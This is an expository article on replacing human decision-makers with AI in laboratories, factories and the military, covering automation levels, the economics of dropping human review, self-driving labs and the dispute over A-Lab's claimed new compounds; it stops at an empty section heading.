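# AI in place of human decision-makers in laboratories, factories and the military, and what is lost

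## What it means to take people out of a decision loop

In some laboratories, factories and armed forces, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or influence decisions that chemists, shift supervisors and officers used to make. They pick the next experiment, adjust a production run, propose a target or attack one. Work in all three fields follows a decision loop, a repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, choosing, acting and checking the result. "Taking people out of the loop" can mean quite different changes, depending on which part of the cycle a machine takes over and what the person there was doing.

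A chemist looking for a better catalyst has to decide which sample to make next. A supervisor in a parts plant sees a vibration reading rising and has to decide whether to stop the line, which costs money even if nothing is wrong. An officer watching a drone feed has to decide whether to strike a vehicle.

### The four stages of a decision

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which divides tasks like these into four stages.

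| Stage | Which sample to make next | Whether to stop the line | Whether to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measure the samples already made | Read the sensors, look at the parts | Collect video, radar and intercepted signals |
| Analysing it | Work out what each sample contains and how well it performs | Judge whether the drift means a worn tool or a bad sensor | Identify the vehicle and who is near it |
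| Choosing an action | Pick the next recipe | Stop, slow down or carry on | Strike, wait or call it off |
| Carrying it out | Weigh, mix and heat | Halt the machines and clear the line | Release and guide the weapon |

A machine can take over any one of these stages and leave the others to people. A sample changer feeds vials into a laboratory instrument overnight, and a chemist reads the results in the morning. An inspection program labels a part as cracked, and a supervisor decides what to do about it. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that dives onto its target and explodes, did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A machine can also make the choice while a person does the analysis that comes before it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*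 (2026) describes laboratory platforms that transport samples and select experiments automatically but depend on an expert to identify the products.

A machine can also take over each stage by degrees. Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale in 1978, and the 2000 paper allowed the level to differ from stage to stage. At the bottom of the scale, the machine gives no help. Over the next steps it lists the options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At step five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at step six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. At higher steps the machine acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at step ten it decides and acts without involving the person. Moving from step five to step six reverses the effect of the person's silence. If the machine recommends stopping a production line and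 the supervisor doesn't respond, the line keeps running at step five but stops at step six.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades laboratory systems on six levels, from 0 to 5. A level 2 system may propose experiments, but people do much of the selecting and approving. A level 3 system selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates its model, all within a question that people fixed beforehand. A level 4 system also formulates subsidiary questions. The levels measure how much people intervene, and the paper says researchers should report reliability and risk separately. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* instead asks who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles physical execution and recovery, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. The four stages don't cover the choice of objective, because they begin after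 somebody has settled what the work is for. For example, a machine could handle every stage of the chemist's next sample even though a person decided to look for a catalyst.

The stages describe tasks better than they predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed that existing models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. One difficulty is that automating a stage changes the work left to people. For example, a supervisor who no longer reads the sensors has less to go on when the software prompts her to decide whether to stop the line. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of a "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers spot a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, as though the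 strengths of the two could just be added together.

### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary sorts systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. A single system can mix these arrangements. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of work loops for AI programs that write software and found that 36 percent included human approval, concentrated on actions that were destructive or financial, or that reached live systems or outside parties.

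Writers define "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues include anyone who can change, approve or immediately implement an individual decision, including people whom others would place "on the loop". The Pentagon uses the term in another way in a revised targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026, which Bloomberg News reviewed (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV). The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and envisions later systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. That wording makes it hard to classify an officer who approves a strike that software proposed, because she approves it before it happens but the software started the process. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's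 AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The same machine can be used with different levels of human control. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The military that owns the drone chooses which arrangement to use.

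Automation and autonomy describe what the machine does, whatever the person's role. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a US aviation design standard, defines it in nearly those terms. Autonomy means that a machine chooses what to do next, within limits set beforehand. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) compares a toy slot car, which sets its own speed along a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Both cope with their surroundings, and the paper finds no precise threshold between automation and autonomy. However, autonomy generally implies some decision-making and adapting to unexpected outcomes.

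A robotic laboratory automates operations that people defined in advance, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, whereas in a self-driving laboratory software picks each experiment, robots run it and the result guides the next choice. PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) describes a US government laboratory partway between the two. One robot there already carried samples to a microscope, but the biologists were still working towards a system in which AI ranks the samples and a robot runs the next logical experiment.

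A machine can have a good deal of autonomy and still have a human in the loop, as the Altius does. A naval mine is cruder, but nobody can intervene once a ship sets it off.

### Where the labels mislead

Suppose an officer no longer watches the drone feed. Instead, software ranks vehicles by how likely they are to be hostile and shows her the top one with a score. She has a few seconds to accept or refuse before the next appears. She is formally in the loop, but the software has gathered the information, analysed it and done most of the choosing, because she cannot consider what it leaves off the screen. She may also favour its advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

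*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an AI agent's proposals only as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration or the firm's policy states. The paper asks for evidence that the approval works: how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and what the screen shows them about the consequences. It also describes a way to test whether reviewers notice errors, by sending them harmless but materially wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. These measures are practical and not specific to banks.

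People often use the phrase "human in the loop" without saying what the person does. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) likens this to greenwashing, because the phrase still implies safety. It also covers very different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that computer scientists apply it to a worker who labels training examples for a learning system. Lawyers in the European Union frequently equate a person's presence in the decision chain with oversight, which the paper treats as a different kind of involvement.

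A person outside the loop can still have control. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that screened oxidants, chemicals that drive a certain kind of reaction, on a real laboratory instrument. A researcher approved the limits of the campaign and started it. Within those limits, the agent requested measurements, interpreted them and flagged samples that had failed to transfer. It could not change the limits or access the instrument directly, because laboratory software validated and logged every request. The agent identified the best oxidant and the amount to use, and an independent analysis of the instrument's signals reproduced its ranking. The researcher did not have to choose each measurement, but had decided beforehand what the agent could do. The officer with a few seconds per vehicle may have very little control, despite approving every strike.

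People have long controlled some weapons through decisions made in advance. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* separates a "policy loop" from a "firing loop". People are in the policy loop for a naval mine because they decide whether and where to lay it, but they are off the firing loop when it explodes. With the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at fast incoming missiles, they are on the firing loop once the system is active.

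The value of such limits depends on whether conditions stay as they were when people set them. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up to seek cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, and the commander's original choice of target gives little guidance on a tank standing alone somewhere else. This form of control suits a chemical screen much better than a battlefield, because the samples stay in place between the approval and the last measurement.

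### Replacing labour and replacing decisions

An organisation can also replace a worker's labour without replacing the worker's decision. Crootof and two other law professors use the elevator as an example. Elevator operators have gone, but passengers still choose when to call the car and which floor to go to. The passenger is therefore "in the loop" if the loop is defined as the whole trip, but not if it is defined as only the movement of the car. This definition matters more with weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed to focus on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. The law professors object that this focus left out the people who build and use target-recommendation software, although a recommendation can have lethal effects.

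In self-driving laboratories, people no longer choose the experiments but still do much of the labour. A technician might, for example, refill the reagents for an experiment that an algorithm selected. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) calls the work that people still do around the machines "care": they translate the aims of an experiment into machine-readable workflows, schedule equipment and reagents, maintain the instruments and resolve unexpected problems.

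The number of people on site is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. A lights-out factory, which runs without workers on the floor, may follow a production plan that people wrote line by line, while workers in a crowded warehouse may take every instruction from software. The number of hours a system runs unattended can also mislead. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cautions that this figure alone can hide the work people do to build the apparatus, intervene during a run and confirm the results by hand.

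### What the person in the loop is for

People in a decision loop do more than make decisions. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person there: to correct the system, to back it up when it fails, to justify its decisions, to protect the dignity of those affected, to bear liability, to show that somebody has done something, to slow things down, to save jobs, or to link the system to its users. One person often fills several of these roles, so an organisation that brings in a machine to do one of them better can unintentionally lose the others. The functions that matter most in laboratories, factories and armed forces are catching errors, preserving skill and knowledge, stopping an action, and answering for the outcome.

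The usual reason for keeping a person in a decision loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a program named MIDAS charge people with fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong, a dismal result for a safeguard. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

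The list of nine roles does not mention skill or knowledge. The closest is the "warm body" role, which preserves a job whether or not the person in it contributes anything. But the backup role depends entirely on skill, because a pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot must still be able to fly. Part of what a chemist or a machinist knows is tacit. People learn it by doing and cannot fully write it down, so an organisation cannot fully preserve it in records when the practice ends.

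Stopping an action overlaps with catching errors, but a person may also want to stop a machine that is working as its designers intended. An officer can judge that a correctly identified target is not worth the deaths of people nearby. Sometimes a person helps just by slowing the system down. Crootof and colleagues give the example of high-frequency trading, where requiring a person to approve each trade would reduce the risks that come from speed. Such a rule deliberately makes the system perform worse by its own measure.

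Answering for the outcome means giving reasons for it and accepting blame or liability if it was wrong. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The officer who sees one score after another formally has the power but has little of the information and almost none of the time, and her superiors can still blame her for the strike.

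## Why organisations hand decisions to machines

The simplest reason to give a decision to a machine is lower cost. Economists study this choice with a task model, which divides production into tasks performed by workers or capital (machines and software). Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of a shirt. Somebody has to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep the accounts and sell the product. Once the technology to automate a task exists, a firm that minimises its costs uses it when the machine's cost per unit of output falls below the worker's.

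Suppose an inspector earns $30 an hour and checks 60 parts an hour, so each check costs 50 cents. A camera system that costs $24 an hour and checks 50 parts an hour brings that down to 48 cents, which gives the firm a reason to switch even though the camera is slower. The inspector was also deciding which parts to scrap, but in the model that decision is just another task with a price.

### What happens to the demand for workers

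Automation takes tasks away from workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks machines haven't taken over (the productivity effect). Other technologies bring workers back into production by creating new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming and maintaining cameras (the reinstatement effect).

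The productivity effect, the new demand for labour that savings create, depends on how much money the machine saves. If an inspector costs 50 cents per part, a camera that costs 5 cents per part saves the firm 45 cents and one that costs 48 cents saves only 2, yet either camera replaces the inspector completely. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the 48-cent camera "so-so", and give automated customer service as an example. They argue that so-so technologies threaten employment and wages more than brilliant ones do, because the small saving creates too little new demand for labour to make up for the jobs lost.

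The economists estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced labour demand in the United States by about 0.48 percent a year, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and capital costs could not explain. The figures end before the current generation of AI.

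Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate the cost of making a decision from the cost of checking whether it was right. In their theoretical model, checking becomes more expensive the longer it takes to learn the outcome. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Experienced checkers need less time but charge more for it, so checking can become more expensive even as it gets faster. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and the economists expect firms to automate many of them anyway.

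### How the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

Speed is another reason for organisations to remove people from decisions. Suppose a decision cycle takes 100 minutes, of which 90 are work and 10 are human review. Dropping the review would shorten the cycle by only 10 percent. Software then makes the work 20 times faster, cutting it to 4.5 minutes. Review still takes 10 minutes, which is now 69 percent of the 14.5-minute cycle, so dropping it would make the cycle 3.2 times faster.

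The general formula is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers with many processors. If a machine can speed up a share *p* of the original time by a factor of *N*, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

In the example, *p* is 0.9 and *N* is 20, so the cycle becomes 6.9 times faster. As long as the review stays, even an infinitely fast machine could not make the cycle more than 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, which is 10 here. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to work with AI agents, where the part that doesn't shrink is the share of the task that is new and needs human thought.

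The formula also gives the gain from dropping review, 1 + N(1 − p)/p. If the machine is 100 times faster than the original process, removing the same 10-minute review would make the cycle about 12 times faster. The pressure on the reviewer therefore grows as the machine gets faster, even if her work stays the same.

This only applies to work that a machine can speed up. If a sample has to sit in a furnace for six hours, a 10-minute review adds less than 3 percent to the cycle, so a laboratory gains very little by removing it. Groups of AI agents also lose time exchanging ambiguous messages in ordinary language, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency term to Amdahl's law to account for this. At 80 percent efficiency, the gain in the example falls from 6.9 to 6.4.

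The calculation also assumes that the machine has to wait for the reviewer. This may be true in a self-driving laboratory, where each result guides the next experiment, but a factory's machines can carry on while an inspector works through a pile of finished parts. If each review takes 10 minutes and a new part arrives every 4.5 minutes, the factory needs three inspectors to keep up. With fewer, some parts go unchecked. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) works through a case in which automatic checks cover a fifth of the output and people check half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, the share falls to 40 percent without any manager deciding to cut review.

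An organisation can also save time by checking only the end of a process. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give an example with three steps:

| Step | Human time to do it by hand | Human time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step goes to whichever option takes less human time, a person does the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 units of human time in total. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final output, the AI succeeds about once in four attempts, so the person has to check about four times. Each check takes 4 units, so the total is only 15.6. The firm gives AI the second step, even though AI usually fails at it, because keeping a person there would add another point where the work has to stop for them.

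Demirer and colleagues also found this pattern in data on occupations and business processes, where AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring ones. But the model assumes that the person recognises every failure from the final output, and that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it. These assumptions are reasonable for a draft report, but much less so for a chemical run that uses up a scarce sample or a military strike, which an officer cannot repeat until it comes out right.

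### When the remaining human step gains value

Speeding up the other steps can also make the human step more valuable. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which one bad step can spoil everything. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, each step has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the expected share of the product's full value that survives that step. Output depends on all the qualities multiplied together, so excellent work at one step cannot make up for terrible work at another.

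Better machines can make a person's skill more valuable. Suppose machines do nine steps and a person does the tenth. If each machine step has a quality of 0.9, the product has only 39 percent of its full value when it reaches the person, and improving the quality of her work from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 4 percent of the full value. If the machine steps improve to 0.99, the product reaches her with 91 percent of its full value, and the same improvement in her work adds about 9 percent, more than twice as much.

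It also matters where the human step comes in the process, because a late mistake destroys more work than an early one. In Kremer's model, firms therefore put their best workers at the end. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared a canvas and another painted most of a figure before Rembrandt painted the face and hands. On this reasoning, an organisation that automates everything except the final review should give that review to one of its most capable people.

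Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extend the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and find that workers' income can rise as long as automation is partial. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return to automating the rest. In the 100-minute example, the organisation could use some of the time saved to triple the review to 30 minutes, and the cycle would take 34.5 minutes, still almost three times as fast as before.

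Whether people end up with better work depends partly on demand. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might then have less work, and firms might need fewer of them. The outcome also depends on which tasks the machine takes. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that automating an occupation's simpler tasks makes the remaining expertise more valuable, while automating its hardest tasks leaves work that more people can do. For the officer who only accepts or refuses a score, the machine has taken the hardest tasks.

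Amdahl's law and the O-ring theory can both apply to the same reviewer, who may be the slowest part of the process and the one whose mistakes do the most damage. Suppose she catches and corrects every bad output, and an uncorrected one would be worthless but harmless. At the original pace, dropping her review yields more good outputs per hour only if over 90 percent would have been good without it. After the speed-up, that threshold falls to 31 percent. The case for speed is therefore strong when failures do little harm and the organisation can discard them, as with a failed sample in a large chemical screen.

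The O-ring argument is stronger when a failure destroys much more than the output itself, as it did with Challenger. It also requires that the person does the step better than a machine would, and a reviewer with ten minutes and a long queue may not. The protection may also be temporary, because valuable steps are attractive to automate. Fortune (2026) reports an economist's argument that scarce computing power will go to the work that matters most for growth, leaving less important jobs to people. Gans accepts that automation's effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation of a job becomes credible.

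### Danger, scarce workers, consistency and lost links

Apart from cost and speed, organisations also automate to keep people out of danger. Botti's thesis on workplace safety analyses automation as a way to eliminate the risks of manual work in confined spaces. The same reason applies to handling explosives or flying over enemy air defences. But danger is a reason to move the person, who can still make the decisions if she operates the machine from somewhere safe.

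A shortage of workers can make automation worthwhile even when the technology is expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this helps explain why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing rapidly, than in the United States. When labour is scarce and wages are high, replacing a worker saves more money, so automation raises productivity more. Shortages can also affect review, because a laboratory that cannot hire enough chemists to run its experiments will struggle to find chemists to check them.

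Machines can also be more consistent than people. Two inspectors may disagree about the same scratch, and one inspector may judge it differently at the end of a shift. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same image every time, which makes results easier to compare. But it also repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a harmless reflection as a crack, it will scrap every part that reflects light that way, whereas a group of inspectors would probably make more varied errors.

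In war, an enemy can jam the radio link between an operator and a weapon, as both sides have done to drones in Ukraine. Adding staff does not help, because no operator can reach the weapon. Designers must decide in advance whether a weapon that loses contact will turn back, destroy itself, or carry on and make its own choices. Jamming is therefore a reason for autonomy only if giving up the mission would be worse than letting the machine decide.

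### Dropping review because a rival may

Competition can lead an organisation to drop a human review it would prefer to keep. Suppose two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. If they are equally fast, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5. If only one drops human review, it is faster and always wins. A side that drops review also makes errors that reduce its payoff by 2 on average. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

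| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A drops review** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 8 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 3 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. Dropping review is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both drop review and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

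Fear alone can produce the same result. Suppose being the only fast side is worth 6 instead of 10, perhaps because neither side wants to attack and each mainly wants to avoid being slower. A side that drops review alone now gets 4, less than the 5 it would get if both kept it, so neither has a reason to drop it first. But a side that keeps review while the other drops it still gets nothing, so each will drop review if it believes there is more than a 25 percent chance that the other will. Two organisations that both want to keep human review could therefore drop it because each suspects the other will.

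Both versions assume that the faster side always beats the slower one. Without that assumption, dropping review in the first game benefits a side only if the faster side's chance of winning is above 70 percent. At 60 percent, a side that drops review while the other keeps it gets 4 and would have done better to keep it too.

Speed plausibly matters a great deal for a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile, where a few seconds determine whether the ship survives. It matters much less for a strike on a building that will still be there next week. A faster factory gains little if its customers care more about reliability, or if the finished parts wait three days for a lorry. A laboratory may want to publish first, but it can lose the credit through an error that review would have caught.

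The choice to drop review also depends on how much harm errors cause, and particularly on who bears it. If a side loses 6 instead of 2 by dropping review, neither side drops it in the first game, even if the faster side always wins. If most of the harm falls on customers or bystanders, the side that dropped review might lose only 1, and an advantage in speed of just over 60 percent is then enough to make dropping it worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect it to become privately rational for firms to deploy systems that nobody has verified, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. They propose liability rules that would make firms pay for the harm. In the first game, a penalty of more than 3 for dropping review would make both sides keep it.

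Rivals that meet repeatedly may keep review without a penalty. Suppose each side keeps its review until the other drops it, and then drops its own for good. Dropping review first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round, so both sides do better by keeping it if the chance of another round is at least 60 percent. This only works if each side can see whether the other still reviews its decisions. A rival can count the drones an army buys or the parts a factory ships, but would have much more trouble finding out whether somebody spent ten minutes checking each decision.

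## Laboratories where machines choose the experiments

A chemist looking for a better material usually has far more possible experiments than she can run. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, study semiconductor films whose growth depends on temperature, curing time, solvent, starting chemicals and concentration. Trying three values of each would take 243 experiments, and ten would take 100,000. Squires (2026), in *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery*, describes a platform the laboratory is building to run such experiments unaided, but scientists still program which ones it runs. A self-driving laboratory can skip most of the 100,000, because each result helps show which others are worth running.

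### How the loop runs

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide a self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and software that coordinates the two and manages the data. If the chemist hands her search for a catalyst to such a laboratory, the loop runs like this:

1. The chemist sets the goal, such as the highest possible yield, and the search space: which ingredients the laboratory may use, in what amounts and at what temperatures.
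2. A statistical model predicts the yield of each recipe in that space and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
3. A rule scores the recipes on both numbers and picks one.
4. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients.
5. Instruments measure the product, and software converts the readings into a yield.
6. The model takes in the new result and revises its predictions, and the loop returns to step 3.

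The chemist acts only in the first step, and the loop can then run very fast. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* ("When the laboratory chooses its next experiment") reports that a platform called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and the platform varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time in small flowing droplets. If a person had needed to approve each experiment, they would have received a new request every six minutes.

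### Choosing between a promising recipe and an uncertain one

According to Lee and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation is the most widely used method for steps 2, 3 and 6 because it can find good conditions in a huge search space with relatively few experiments. The model in step 2 is called a surrogate model because its predictions stand in for experiments nobody has run. The rule in step 3 is called an acquisition function.

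Suppose the best catalyst so far gives a yield of 70 percent, and the laboratory can test one of two new recipes. Recipe A resembles recipes that have already worked, while Recipe B uses an ingredient the laboratory has barely tried.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 72% | 66% |
| Uncertainty (standard deviation) | 2 points | 12 points |
| Chance of beating 70% | 84% | 37% |
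| Expected improvement on 70% | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |

Recipe A has the higher predicted yield and is much more likely to beat the current best. But it will probably beat it by only a little, whereas recipe B could plausibly reach 80 percent or more. If B fails, the chemist still has her 70 percent recipe and has lost one experiment. A common acquisition function, expected improvement, therefore counts any result below the current best as an improvement of zero, and averages over all the results the model considers possible. If the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula is

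EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f) / σ

Here *μ* is the predicted yield, *σ* is the uncertainty and *f* is the best yield so far. Φ(*z*) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. For recipe B, *z* is −4/12 and the formula gives 3.1 points, so the rule picks B.

Suppose the robots make recipe B and the instruments measure a yield of 58 percent, with a measurement error of about 3 points. The model's prediction for B drops from 66 to about 58.5 percent, and its uncertainty shrinks from 12 points to about 3. Predictions for similar recipes also fall, so the failed experiment rules out a whole region of the search space. B now has almost no chance of beating 70 percent, so the rule picks A next.

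Another acquisition function adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction and picks the option with the highest total. If the multiple is 1, A scores 74 and B scores 78, so the laboratory tests B. If the multiple is 0.5, A scores 73 and B scores 72, so it tests A. Whoever sets the multiple decides how strongly the search favors uncertain options, but doesn't choose the individual experiments. Neither function treats a fire as worse than a poor yield unless someone builds that in.

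The method also depends on step 5. If the software mistakenly reports a yield of 80 percent for recipe B, the model will raise its predictions for similar recipes and the rule will select more of them for the robots to make. Yield is fairly simple to measure in many reactions, but working out what a solid is made of can be much harder, and the best-known self-driving laboratory had trouble doing this.

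### A-Lab and the 41 new compounds

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic solids by mixing powders and baking them. Its builders had to adapt the furnaces and instruments to a central AI-controlled hub and, according to Berkeley Lab, built some equipment from scratch, including a shaker to get the baked material out. The targets were compounds that a public database, the Materials Project, listed as theoretical. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients and measured the product. An algorithm then judged whether the synthesis had worked and, if it hadn't, changed the recipe.

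In November 2023 the team published its results in *Nature*. Over 17 days A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day and produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71 percent, as Chemistry World (2024) reported. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then worked with their team to check every compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

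The argument is about how to read a diffraction pattern. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, they scatter at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. To identify the crystal, a chemist uses a method called Rietveld refinement, which involves proposing a structure, calculating the pattern it would produce and adjusting the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Different structures can produce nearly identical patterns, so a good match doesn't prove that the proposed structure is correct.

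The problem is worst when two elements can swap places. The Materials Project predicted a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, Mg3NiO4, in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions. The two metals can also share positions at random, and chemists had studied such disordered mixtures for many years. The ordered version should produce extra peaks, including one at about 21 degrees. Those peaks were missing from A-Lab's pattern, which closely matched the known mixture.

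A-Lab's results included 36 full successes, in which the target made up more than half of the sample by weight, and seven partial ones. (Two of these 43 needed human help with the synthesis, which leaves the 41 in the headline claim.) Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 full successes:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
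| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

Five of the compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a lead-based pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must test whether known materials could explain the same pattern, not just whether the target matches it. A-Lab's automated analysis did not include this basic scientific check.

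### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 and posted additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Palgrave told Chemistry World that the refinement was at "completely novice human level", and told VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that some human verification was still needed.

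In a 2026 correction, the A-Lab team upheld its original conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. The success rate is now 36 out of 57 targets, or 63 percent. These are not the same 36 as the full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the team also explained in the correction that "new" meant new to its prediction platform, and that the team counted partially disordered versions of a target as successes.

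Chemists may have made a material decades ago even if it is new to a prediction platform, so the correction effectively withdraws the claim that drew most of the attention. If a disordered version of a compound counts as a success, many of the 24 compounds in the critics' largest category are no longer failures. The two sides still disagree about how well the patterns identify some of the samples. The critics had to reconstruct A-Lab's data from published graphs, and they didn't claim that their own fits were definitive.

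The correction supports a narrower claim, that robots and software can plan and carry out weeks of solid-state chemistry and often make roughly what they set out to make. The machines were better at choosing and carrying out experiments than at working out what they had made.

Part of the trouble came from the list of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients with an electric arc, and most didn't form in the predicted structure. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before. The team had used the databases to screen out known compounds, but a later, more thorough literature search found papers on three of the compounds they had made. So people working by hand ran into the same gaps in the databases as A-Lab did, but these researchers found the earlier papers before publishing.

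Choosing targets with more chemical judgement may help. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and others of one well-understood family of compounds, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected, and suggest that chemists' intuition about that family may be part of the reason.

Human review would not have slowed A-Lab much. An expert would have had to check two or three compounds a day to keep up with the 41 it claimed in 17 days, and the furnaces could have carried on with other samples in the meantime. Speed was therefore a weak reason to leave the final identification to software, although doing so was a fair way to test how far an autonomous laboratory could get. Human experts confirmed the final identifications in a more recent study, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), which used A-Lab for its reactions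 and a program called Dara to rank the possible identities of each product. *MatOS* (2026), which presents software for running materials research with AI agents, cites the correction as evidence that records from autonomous laboratories need independent verification.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making protein

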